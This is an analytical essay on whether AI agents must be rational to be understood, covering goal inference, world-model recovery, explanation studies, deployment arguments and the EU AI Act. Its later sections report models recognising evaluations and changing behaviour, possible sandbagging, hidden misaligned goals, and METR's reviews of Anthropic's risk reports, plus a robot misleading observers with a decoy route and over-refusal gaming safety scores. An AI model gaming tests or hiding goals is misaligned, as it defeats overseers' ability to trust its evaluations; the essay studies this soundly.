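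Nick Chater writes in his Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science article on rationality that people typically view rationality as a prerequisite for interpreting a person, an animal or an AI system as having mental states. This is narrower than the claim that all understanding requires rationality, since people understand clocks and storms without attributing mental states to them. Chater leaves open whether explaining black-box AI systems will require theories of rationality.

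Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, go further and include rationality and explainability in their definition of an AI agent. The agents they favour calculate which action to take from explicit beliefs and preferences, which an observer can inspect. If one of these agents behaves unexpectedly, Wilson and colleagues attribute this to its beliefs, its preferences or its model of the world, because the decision step is rational by construction. This may be a good way to build agents that people can explain, but it is not evidence that other agents must be rational for people to understand them, because the definition already requires both properties.

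### Separating a goal from the way an agent pursues it

When an observer guesses an agent's goals and its rationality together, a mistake about one can mask a mistake about the other. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalized this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They consider an observer who knows an agent's complete policy π and wants to infer its goal. They describe the agent by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner covers everything about how the agent pursues its goals, including its biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observations if p(R) = π.

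Any reward function is compatible with any policy π, because some planner ignores the reward and always outputs π. The corridor robot, which goes if the corridor is clear, shows how different the compatible pairs of planner and reward function can be. The first three readings in the table follow a recipe that Armstrong and Mindermann give for any policy, and the fourth is one that an engineer might prefer. In the last two columns, a helper program takes over the robot and maximises the reward it has inferred, with the four situations equally common.

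| Reading | Supposed reward | Supposed planner | What the helper does | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | 1 for going when clear or recharging when blocked, otherwise 0 | Picks the highest reward | Goes if clear | 7.25 |
| Anti-rational | −1 for going when clear or recharging when blocked, otherwise 0 | Picks the lowest reward | Goes if blocked | 4.75 |
| No goal | 0 for everything | Follows the rule whatever the reward | Anything | 4 to 8 |
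| Rational but blind to the battery | The payoff table | Picks the best action for the corridor reading | Also checks the battery | 8 |

All four readings predict the same actions, so observing the robot further can't show which is correct. Yet the helper's results range from the best possible to the worst. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that this danger is general. For any policy a helper adopts, some reward function compatible with the observations makes its loss at least half the maximum possible loss.

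When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward gives the policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. The first three readings add only a few symbols to the policy, so they are among the simplest compatible pairs. Simplicity can't separate a goal from its opposite either, since turning any reading into its opposite takes only two minus signs, one on the planner and one on the reward.

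The engineer's interpretation of the corridor robot requires eight payoffs and an account of the missing battery reading, while the other three interpretations require little more than "go if clear". Favoring the simplest interpretation would therefore disfavor the engineer's, which is the only one that leads the helper to the best policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is less complete for human goals, which are their main interest. They conjecture that any sensible account of a person's goals and biases is more complex than the three degenerate ones. Their evidence is that such an account would need a lot of detail. For example, it would have to cover an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The result also depends on the programming language used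 to measure complexity, because someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is the simplest.

The theorem supports part of the philosophers' argument, since an observer who sees only behaviour must assume something about the planner. But the observer need not assume that the agent is rational. Someone who knew that a robot always picked the lowest-scoring action could learn as much about its scores as they could from a robot known to always pick the highest.

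People can also inspect the internals of an artificial agent. The corridor robot's code contains no scores, so an engineer who reads it can rule out every interpretation in which the robot compares rewards. If a robot does compare scores, however, its code may not show whether it maximises R or minimises −R, because the two calculations differ only in their signs. Engineers would normally say that its goal is whatever its actions tend to increase. This convention involves a little charity, and it is hard to make sense of talk about an agent's goals without it.

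### Recovering what a capable agent knows

Goals are easier to deal with if a tester can assign them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if an agent succeeds often enough at many long tasks, its policy contains an accurate predictive model of its environment. The theorem has these conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of situations, and the agent can always observe which one it is in.
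- The agent has at least two actions, and some sequence of actions can lead from any situation to any other.
- The probability that an action leads from one situation to another stays the same over time.
- The agent accepts goals as instructions and doesn't choose its actions at random. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between sequences, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
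- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that a given action leads from one situation to another, and P̂ the estimate that a tester recovers from the policy. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, suppose a new delivery robot can follow such instructions. When it sets out with a high battery through a clear corridor, the battery is still high afterwards with probability 0.7. To find this number, a tester offers the robot a choice of two goals. One is to recharge first and then make ten such trips, at most r of which leave the battery high. The other is to set out first and then make ten such trips, more than r of which leave the battery high. Between trips, the robot can take as long as it needs to return to the same starting situation.

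A perfect agent picks whichever goal is more likely to succeed. If r is 6, the chance of more than 6 high batteries is 65%, so the robot's first action is to go. If r is 7, the chance of at most 7 is 62%, so its first action is to recharge. The switch between 6 and 7 shows that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. The tester learns this from the robot's first actions, without watching any of the trips.

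A goal of ten trips has depth 21, because it has one sub-goal for the first action and two for each trip. For P = 0.7 and a perfect agent, the theorem limits the error to 0.14 at this depth and to 0.05 at depth 201. The limit at depth 201 is also 0.14 for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate. We can therefore learn a lot from long tasks even about agents that usually fail at them. The theorem is less informative about rare events. If P is 0.01, the limit for a perfect agent at depth 201 is also about 0.01, so the agent might not know that the event can happen.

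Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents, whose goals all concern what happens immediately after their first action. Such an agent can perform perfectly if it knows which action is most likely to succeed, even if it doesn't know how likely. It will choose the same action whether two actions' chances of success are 90% and 10% or 52% and 51%. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any useful limit on the probabilities from its policy. The three original delivery robots make one choice and have one fixed objective, so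 their actions are not evidence that they can predict anything.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that flips a coin between two goals always achieves at least half the best success rate, but nothing can be learned from its choices. The paper also extends the theorem to agents that can't fully observe their situation, even one that can't tell any of its situations apart. This is possible because the goals refer to the real situations, and the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could perform perfectly without knowing the underlying world.

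### What the policy leaves hidden

Richens and colleagues assume competence but not rationality, by which they mean following the axioms of decision theory. In this report's terms, however, their competence is a form of output rationality, with success at the assigned goal as the objective. The theorem therefore links rationality to understanding, because if an agent is rational enough over enough long goals, people can find out what it must have learned about its environment. The theorem doesn't imply that other agents have learned nothing since, as Richens and colleagues note, an agent might have a good model and fail because it plans badly.

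The recovery method uses only the agent's choices, so it works even if the weights are secret. For the same reason, it can't show where in a network the information is or how the network uses it. The tester would recover the same model from an agent that simulates each plan and from a lookup table with the same policy. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" can mean anything from a video generator to a policy that contains a model only implicitly, and the theorem establishes only that the agent has the implicit kind.

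Finding where a network represents its environment requires examining the network's internals. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability typically train a second program to read the state of the environment, such as the position of pieces on a game board, from the network's activations. They then alter those activations and check whether the agent acts as if the environment had changed. The theorem gives them a reason to expect such a representation, because the policy is computed from the activations.

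The recovered model also describes the real environment, which may differ from what the agent believes. To recover those beliefs, Richens and colleagues have to assume instead that the agent would be acting competently if they were true. This assumption is close to the coherence that Davidson and Dennett require.

### Broken and biased agents

Suppose a damaged chip in the network robot makes the battery input always read "high". An engineer who finds the damage can predict that the robot will set out on a low battery whenever the corridor is clear, and can confirm this by running the network with that input held at "high". Neither step requires the engineer to assume that the robot acts sensibly. Dennett agrees, and holds that people can predict a malfunction only from the physical stance.

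As a follower of Davidson might reply, "battery input" and "damage" already imply a standard of correct working. But that standard applies only to what designers built one component to do, and it doesn't require the whole agent's beliefs and actions to be consistent with one another. An engineer can also calculate what an untrained network with random weights will do and trace why, even though the network has no purpose it could fail to fulfill.

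People can also model an agent whose mistakes are regular. A common method of inferring goals assumes that an agent is "noisily rational", meaning that it chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. For the delivery robot,

P(Go) = e^Q(Go) / (e^Q(Go) + e^Q(Recharge)).

When the battery is low and the corridor is clear, going is worth 5 and recharging is worth 8, so the robot should go about 5% of the time, but the corridor robot goes every time. After ten such trips, an observer who assumes that mistakes are random will almost certainly conclude that the robot values going more than recharging. If the observer instead considers that the robot may have no battery reading, they can explain all ten trips without changing the payoffs.

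Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that models specific human biases, such as planning only a short way ahead, while inferring people's preferences. The method for recovering world models can work despite a stranger bias. A contrary robot that always pursued the less likely of the two goals would switch its first action at the same value of r, but in the opposite direction. A tester could detect this bias by setting r to 10, because a contrary robot would then pursue the impossible goal of finding more than ten high batteries in ten trips. The tester could still recover the probability from the robot's choices, even though the robot would fail badly at its instructions.

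Defenders of the rationality assumption can answer that all these models start with a rational agent and then make it less rational. Dennett describes the method in much this way, with the observer first assuming perfect rationality and then revising downwards. As exceptions accumulate, predictions become more cumbersome, until the observer drops the assumption and predicts from the agent's design. In cases such as self-deception, Dennett thinks there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs a person has.

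This makes rationality a starting point that observers can abandon and still understand the agent in another way. Some philosophers also doubt that an agent must be rational for others to attribute beliefs to it. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore question whether attributing beliefs inherently involves standards for what an agent ought to think.

### Predictable outcomes and unpredictable moves

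Even perfect rationality may not help an observer predict what an agent will do next. An amateur who plays a world champion can be confident of losing but can't predict the moves that will beat them. To predict a perfect player's moves from the intentional stance, an observer has to find the best move each time, and anyone who could do that reliably would also be a perfect player.

Dennett points out that the intentional stance still narrows down what an agent might do. A typical chess position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. Outside chess, the stance often predicts the result of someone's actions better than the details. If someone phones home to say that they are bringing the boss to dinner and agrees to pick up some wine, a listener can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle, without knowing anything about the traffic on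 the way.

How well an observer can predict an agent by assuming it is rational depends on the task and the observer. The delivery robot's payoff table is small enough for anyone to find the best action, so an observer who assumes the robot is rational can predict every move. In a winning seven-piece chess ending, an observer can predict that a program using the tablebase will eventually give checkmate. Someone with access to the tablebase can also look up the best next move, but in the longest wins even strong players would struggle to find that move unaided. If two actions are equally good, as with two identical chargers, even an observer who knows all the payoffs can't tell which one a rational robot will choose.

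Irrational agents can be easier to predict than rational ones. A robot that always chooses to go performs badly, but an observer can soon predict its next action. Rationality is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting single moves. It helps more with predicting results when an agent is better at its task than the observer.

### Explicable, predictable and legible behaviour

People who work near robots need to make such judgements quickly, and often from movement alone. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, distinguish three senses in which they might find a robot's behaviour understandable:

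- Explicable behaviour is close to what an observer expects from a robot with a known goal.
- Predictable behaviour leaves little doubt about how the robot will carry out the rest of its plan, given a known goal.
- Legible behaviour leaves little doubt about which goal the robot is pursuing.

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot whose arm sticks out and might hit the wall. It takes a longer route to be safe, which seems inexplicable to an observer who doesn't know about the arm. But if the longer route has no turn-offs, the observer can predict the rest of the journey as soon as the robot is on it. When two equally short routes lead to the same door, either would be explicable, but the observer can't predict which the robot will take.

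What counts as explicable often depends on an assumption of rationality, because observers expect a robot to move efficiently and find a wasteful route strange. Observers don't need that assumption to predict the rest of a journey along a route with no turnings. How legible the robot's destination is depends on what the observer assumes. An observer who assumes that the robot takes the shortest route can rule out a door as soon as the robot takes a step that would be wasted if it were heading there, while one who assumes only that the robot will arrive eventually can't rule out the door as long as any route to it remains open.

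Expectations can also come from experience. Some of the studies that Chakraborti and colleagues review used people's feedback to learn what they expect, without assuming that they expect the best plan. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that robots will have less need to behave explicably as people get used to their quirks. A caretaker who sees the robot take the long way round every morning will come to expect it, whether or not there is a good reason.

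An observer who assumes that a robot is rational can also be easier to deceive. A robot can exploit the expectation that it will move efficiently by heading towards a decoy door before turning to its real destination. An observer without that expectation would be less sure of the robot's goal, and so less likely to be confidently wrong.

### What each kind of understanding requires

Davidson and Dennett require an agent's beliefs, goals and actions to fit together, which is different from output rationality. The rule robot misled by its faulty sensor loses points, yet its action makes sense if it took the battery to be high. An agent that skilfully pursues a goal its owner never intended can also make sense while scoring badly on the owner's objective. So even if Davidson and Dennett are right, people can understand an agent that doesn't serve the stated objective.

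A mechanism explanation does not require the agent to be rational in either sense, because it describes the causes of an action. Those causes can include a damaged chip or a random weight.

Reason explanations need some fit between beliefs, goals and actions, because they work by showing that an action was sensible from the agent's point of view. The fit can be partial, since one known bias leaves most of an agent's reasons intact. But if any belief could lead to any action, citing the belief would explain nothing. A good fit also doesn't make the explanation faithful. The corridor robot acts as though it wants points and can't see its battery, but its code contains no desire for points and doesn't calculate them.

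Interpretability doesn't require rationality, as the corridor robot's readable but faulty rule shows. When a network is too large to trace, assuming that it is rational can still help researchers decide what to look for. Dennett says they may describe part of a system as sending a message or giving a command, but they must then find the simpler mechanism that performs that function. Until they do, their explanation assumes the intelligence it was supposed to explain.

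## Whether rationality must be shown first in deployment

Someone deciding whether to put an agent to work has a practical reason to ask about its performance before anything else. A building manager gains little from a delivery robot with readable code and truthful explanations if it keeps making the wrong choice. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Nobody should deploy an agent that serves its purpose badly.
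2. Understanding such an agent, or explaining its actions, doesn't make it serve its purpose any better.
3. The agent's owner must therefore show that it performs well enough before its interpretability or explainability counts in its favour.

This is a reconstruction. Several writers defend parts of it, usually while discussing whether doctors or judges may rely on an opaque model, but they don't present it as a general ordering of the three properties.

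Whether an agent serves its purpose badly depends on the alternative. When the four situations are equally common, the corridor robot averages 7.25 points, the same as a robot that never leaves its charger. In the building where the low-and-clear situation makes up 70% of runs, it averages 5.9 points against 7.7 for staying put. The manager there would do better to leave it on its charger, even though anyone can read its rule and explain each of its trips.

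The second premise is weaker than it looks, because people can act on what they understand. Reading the corridor robot's rule doesn't itself improve the robot, but an engineer who reads it can see which check is missing. Adding that check raises the average to 8 points in either building.

A similar argument can put interpretability first. Suppose a court refuses to use any model that defendants cannot inspect. Good performance doesn't make a model readable, so one could argue that a vendor must show the model is readable before its accuracy counts. The main reason to put performance first is that people usually want interpretability for another purpose, such as catching mistakes, whereas the agent exists to serve the objective. This reason is weaker where people have a claim to an explanation in its own right, as a defendant arguably does.

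### Relying on what works before knowing why

The risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, comes closest to setting a general order for showing these properties. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and treats validity and reliability as the base for the others, including explainability and interpretability. A system is valid if objective evidence shows that it meets the requirements of its intended use. However, NIST considers a system undesirable if it is accurate but opaque, or transparent but inaccurate, so in its scheme good performance is necessary but not sufficient for trustworthiness.

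In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London defends opaque models by comparing them with medical treatments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. London argues that medicine should likewise judge a model by whether it works reliably for a particular task.

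A treatment with a convincing explanation can also do harm. After a heart attack, patients with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors used to prescribe drugs to suppress the irregular beats. Echt and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, tested two of these drugs on patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. Of the 755 patients who received a drug, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who received a placebo. Doctors had a plausible reason to expect the drugs to help, and it took a trial to show that they didn't.

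The comparison with drugs is less reassuring for models tested only on old records. A clinical trial measures what happens to patients when doctors use a treatment. A trial that used the pneumonia project's asthma rule to decide admissions could have exposed the fault that wasn't visible in the records, but perhaps only after patients had died at home. London's standard is sound here if "works" means that patients do better, but understanding the model was a much safer way than a trial to find out that they wouldn't.

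In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) recommend thorough validation instead of relying on explanations of individual decisions. One of their examples is the heat map, which highlights the parts of a medical image that most influenced a model. A doctor who sees a highlighted patch of lung still has to guess whether the model responded to a sign of disease or to something irrelevant in the same place. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that such methods can help developers and auditors examine a model as a whole, so they object mainly to using them in decisions about individual patients.

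Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give this position a philosophical basis. They argue that people can be justified in trusting an algorithm's results if the process that produces them is reliable, even if nobody can follow it. Evidence of reliability can come from verification and validation, robustness tests, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. They also distinguish trusting a result from being justified in acting on it. A doctor could trust a model's prediction that surgery will prolong a patient's life and still have to ask whether the patient wants the surgery.

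Two of these sources of evidence are hard to obtain for a new agent, because it has no history of use and experts may know little about how it works. A manager who wants a record of safe operation before deploying a robot can only get one by deploying some robots first, perhaps in a quiet corridor with someone nearby.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Explanations could make up for an agent's faults if people used them to override bad actions. Suppose a supervisor reviews each trip that the corridor robot is about to make and can send it to recharge instead. Let c be the share of bad trips that the supervisor stops, and w the share of good trips that the supervisor stops by mistake. Each correct stop gains 3 points and each mistaken one loses 3, so when the four situations are equally common,

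average payoff = 7.25 + 0.75(c − w).

A perfect supervisor raises the average to 8. A supervisor who stops 60% of the bad trips and 20% of the good ones raises it to 7.55. If an explanation makes the supervisor trust the robot more, the supervisor will stop fewer trips of both kinds, and the explanation helps only if the share of good trips stopped falls further than the share of bad ones.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The researchers varied whether the model used two features of each apartment or eight, and whether participants could see its calculation, while keeping its predictions the same. People who saw the calculation with two features were better at predicting the model's output, so the model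 was more interpretable to them. But they didn't follow its advice more closely, and people who could see the calculation were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, which the researchers suspect was due to information overload.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether reviews were positive or negative and to answer questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People did better with the advice, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, which in the robot's terms means that both c and w fell.

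Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with language models in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In an experiment with 308 people, explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies, presumably because they then had something to check.

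*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze themselves. The corridor robot's supervisor would probably find the battery level displayed next to each decision more useful than a fluent paragraph about the robot's priorities.

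An explanation's effect may also depend on whether its audience still thinks the agent acts sensibly. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to model an observer who has stopped believing that a robot is rational. A supervisor who has twice rescued the robot from the corridor because its battery was flat will no longer be convinced by "I'm going because the trip is worthwhile". The robot might therefore need a good record before explanations of this kind can work. A plain report that the battery is at 9% would still be useful to a supervisor who distrusts the robot's judgement.

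Overall, the studies support the second premise for the explanations people commonly see while making quick decisions. They are much weaker evidence about engineers, who may have days to analyze an agent and can change it once they find a fault.

### Choosing a readable agent from the start

Rudin also doubts that explanations can make up for a model's opacity, and urges people to build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. An explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, so nobody would need the original. One that matches only 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and a user doesn't know which cases those are.

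Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require companies that introduce black-box models to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. Under both proposals, someone must measure the models' performance before choosing between them on interpretability. On this point Rudin agrees with the deployment argument, but disagrees with its defenders about how often opaque models are worth using.

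Rudin thinks interpretable models often perform as well as black-box models when the data consist of meaningful, structured features, such as a patient's age and diagnoses. This isn't always true for agents. In simulated running and walking, Ringer and Tokic's decision trees earned about half as much reward as the original networks, so Rudin's rule, which applies only when performance is equal, would not exclude those networks.

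A readable model also shows people which facts counted in a decision about them, so they can challenge errors much more easily. Overall accuracy doesn't measure this benefit. Even a perfect formula gives bad results if someone enters the wrong facts. Rudin describes a prisoner who was refused parole because of an error in the information behind his COMPAS score.

Vijayaraghavan and Badea suggest a minimum level of interpretability that varies with the kind of agent. They treat interpretability in moral decisions as a debugging tool for correcting and preventing errors. They argue that people can trust an opaque agent if it combines built-in principles with learning from data, since they can then compare its actions with what those principles recommend. They are less willing to trust an agent that has learned only from examples, because it might have memorised enough to match a moral person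 on every test without any guarantee that it will do so in new situations.

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* goes further in the opposite direction from the deployment argument, claiming that opacity is a "first-order failure mode" in systems that plan and act over long periods. It argues that developers must design transparency into these systems instead of adding it later as a diagnostic. This is convincing as advice about when to build the tools, because an engineer can trace an early error in a long run only if the system was already recording its steps. But a team could build in such records from the start and still make deployment depend on performance.

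### When the test has the wrong objective

A competent agent is more dangerous than an incompetent one if it pursues the wrong objective. Suppose an engineer enters the delivery robot's payoffs with the signs reversed. A robot that maximises these payoffs takes the worse action every time and earns an average of 4 points on the real payoff table, while the robot that flips a coin between Go and Recharge earns an average of 6.

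The reversed robot is irrational by the definition used here, since the stated objective is the real payoff table. A test against that table would show this immediately. But if the tester uses the same mistaken table as the engineer, the robot gets a perfect score. Showing that an agent is rational is therefore reassuring only if the objective in the test is what people actually want.

Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* gives a realistic example. If developers measure safety by how often a model refuses questions about suicide and self-harm, a model that refuses all of them gets an excellent score, even though it never directs anyone to help. Anthropic recommends instead measuring whether responses make harm more or less likely. It also recommends testing long conversations as well as single questions, because people can extract harmful information gradually, and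 warns that results can change with details such as the order of the answer options.

Interpretability can only partly help with this problem. A reader can see from the corridor robot's rule that it ignores the battery, but not that the building has a fire exit the robot must not block. The reader has to know what the objective left out before they can notice that it is missing from the code.

### Tests that the agent can recognise

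Even with the right objective, a test may not show how an agent will behave in use. Qian and colleagues' experiments showed that an agent's losses can grow when its environment changes. An agent may also behave differently in use if it can tell when it is being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models sometimes recognised evaluations and changed their behaviour. The company acknowledges that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. It also considers it possible for a model to "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, because someone told it to or by its own choice.

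Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 2% of the rest. In 1,000 tests it will misbehave about twice, an apparent rate of 0.2%. If it recognises that it is in real use and behaves there as it does in the unrecognised tests, the true rate is 2%, ten times higher.

Evidence from inside the model can show whether such tests are valid. If evaluators find signs that the model believes, without saying so, that it is being tested, as in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they have reason to distrust good results from the same tests. In such a case, they need interpretability before they can show that the agent performs well, which contradicts the argument's conclusion that rationality must be shown first.

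Testing before deployment can be dangerous too, as the Mythos 5 incident showed, and developers sometimes switch off a model's safeguards to measure its underlying behaviour. Ryan reports that Anthropic has since hardened its test environments and temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access. Any requirement that an agent show good performance before deployment therefore also needs to limit what the agent can do during testing.

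### What supported a verdict of low risk

Two reviews of Anthropic's models by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, show how evaluators combine these kinds of evidence. The reviews mainly address misalignment, which is when a model has goals or behaviour its developer did not intend.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through its own actions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It was less satisfied with some of the reasoning:

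| Anthropic's claim | Did METR agree? | METR's view of the analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its training methods are relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Yes | Sufficient |
| Its assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Yes | Sufficient |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain | Significant issues |
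| Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Yes | Significant issues |

The assessment used simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internals, monitoring of early use and outside testing. METR worried that the model could recognise when a scenario was simulated, and noted that the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour. It was also unconvinced by the evidence about the limits of the model's abilities, which came mainly from a small survey of Anthropic's employees.

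METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. This kind of evidence is valuable, but it can't satisfy a requirement to show good performance before deployment. It is also better at ruling out frequent problems than rare ones, and a model with dangerous goals might not act on them in its first few weeks.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a similar case for newer models, mainly Mythos 5 and one it calls Model 2. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The evidence for this includes experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, how these models were trained, and an assessment of their behaviour.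 The limitations it lists include that covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes and that capabilities may change suddenly as models grow.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

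The October review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed during its review. However, they could not check the company's account against evidence of their own.

The evaluators accepted a low risk although nobody had first shown, as the deployment argument recommends, that the models would reliably serve the right objective everywhere people used them. They did so mainly because the models seemed unable to do catastrophic harm even if they tried. That reason weakens as models improve, so greater competence at ordinary tasks can remove part of the case for deploying them. Evaluators will then need better evidence about what the models are trying to do, which current interpretability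 tools can only partly provide.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has separate requirements for accuracy, transparency and explanation. Its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices.

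*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. According to *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. The act therefore sets no single threshold, and a provider that chose an unsuitable measure of accuracy could declare a high figure that was of little use to buyers.

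Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can override the system and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The experiments on overreliance suggest that a warning and an explanation may not be enough to achieve this.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives the affected person a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most Annex III systems, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This wouldn't normally help a customer with a late parcel, but it could help someone whose loan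 application a bank rejected.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems, the National Law Review reports. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, notes that the postponement does not cover some other transparency duties, including those of companies whose AI systems interact directly with people.

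| Requirement | Who must meet it | Date of application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Provider of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| Transparency to deployers (Article 13) | Provider of a high-risk system | Same dates |
| Explanation of individual decisions (Article 86) | Deployer of most Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 in the original timetable |
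| Telling people that they are interacting with an AI (Article 50) | Provider | 2 August 2026 |

The start date for the right to an explanation is less certain than the others. *Article 86* was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 86* page shows that it is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements, so the right may formally exist already. But it depends on a system being high-risk under Annex III, and the main rules for those systems don't apply until December 2027, so its practical effect before then is unclear.

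The act doesn't rank these requirements. Once they apply, a high-risk system must be both accurate and transparent before its provider can sell it, and a high score on one doesn't make up for failing the other. A particular decision can be explained only after it has been made, but the right to an explanation doesn't depend on the system's accuracy, and people judged by an inaccurate system may need one most.

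The consumer organisation BEUC defends the right to explanation on these grounds in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), arguing that people can't challenge unfair or erroneous decisions if they have no idea why a company made them. Suppose a lender's system decides 10,000 applications and gets 95% of them right. That may be accurate enough to deploy, but 500 applicants have received the wrong decision, and none of them can tell from the accuracy figure whether theirs was one of the mistakes.
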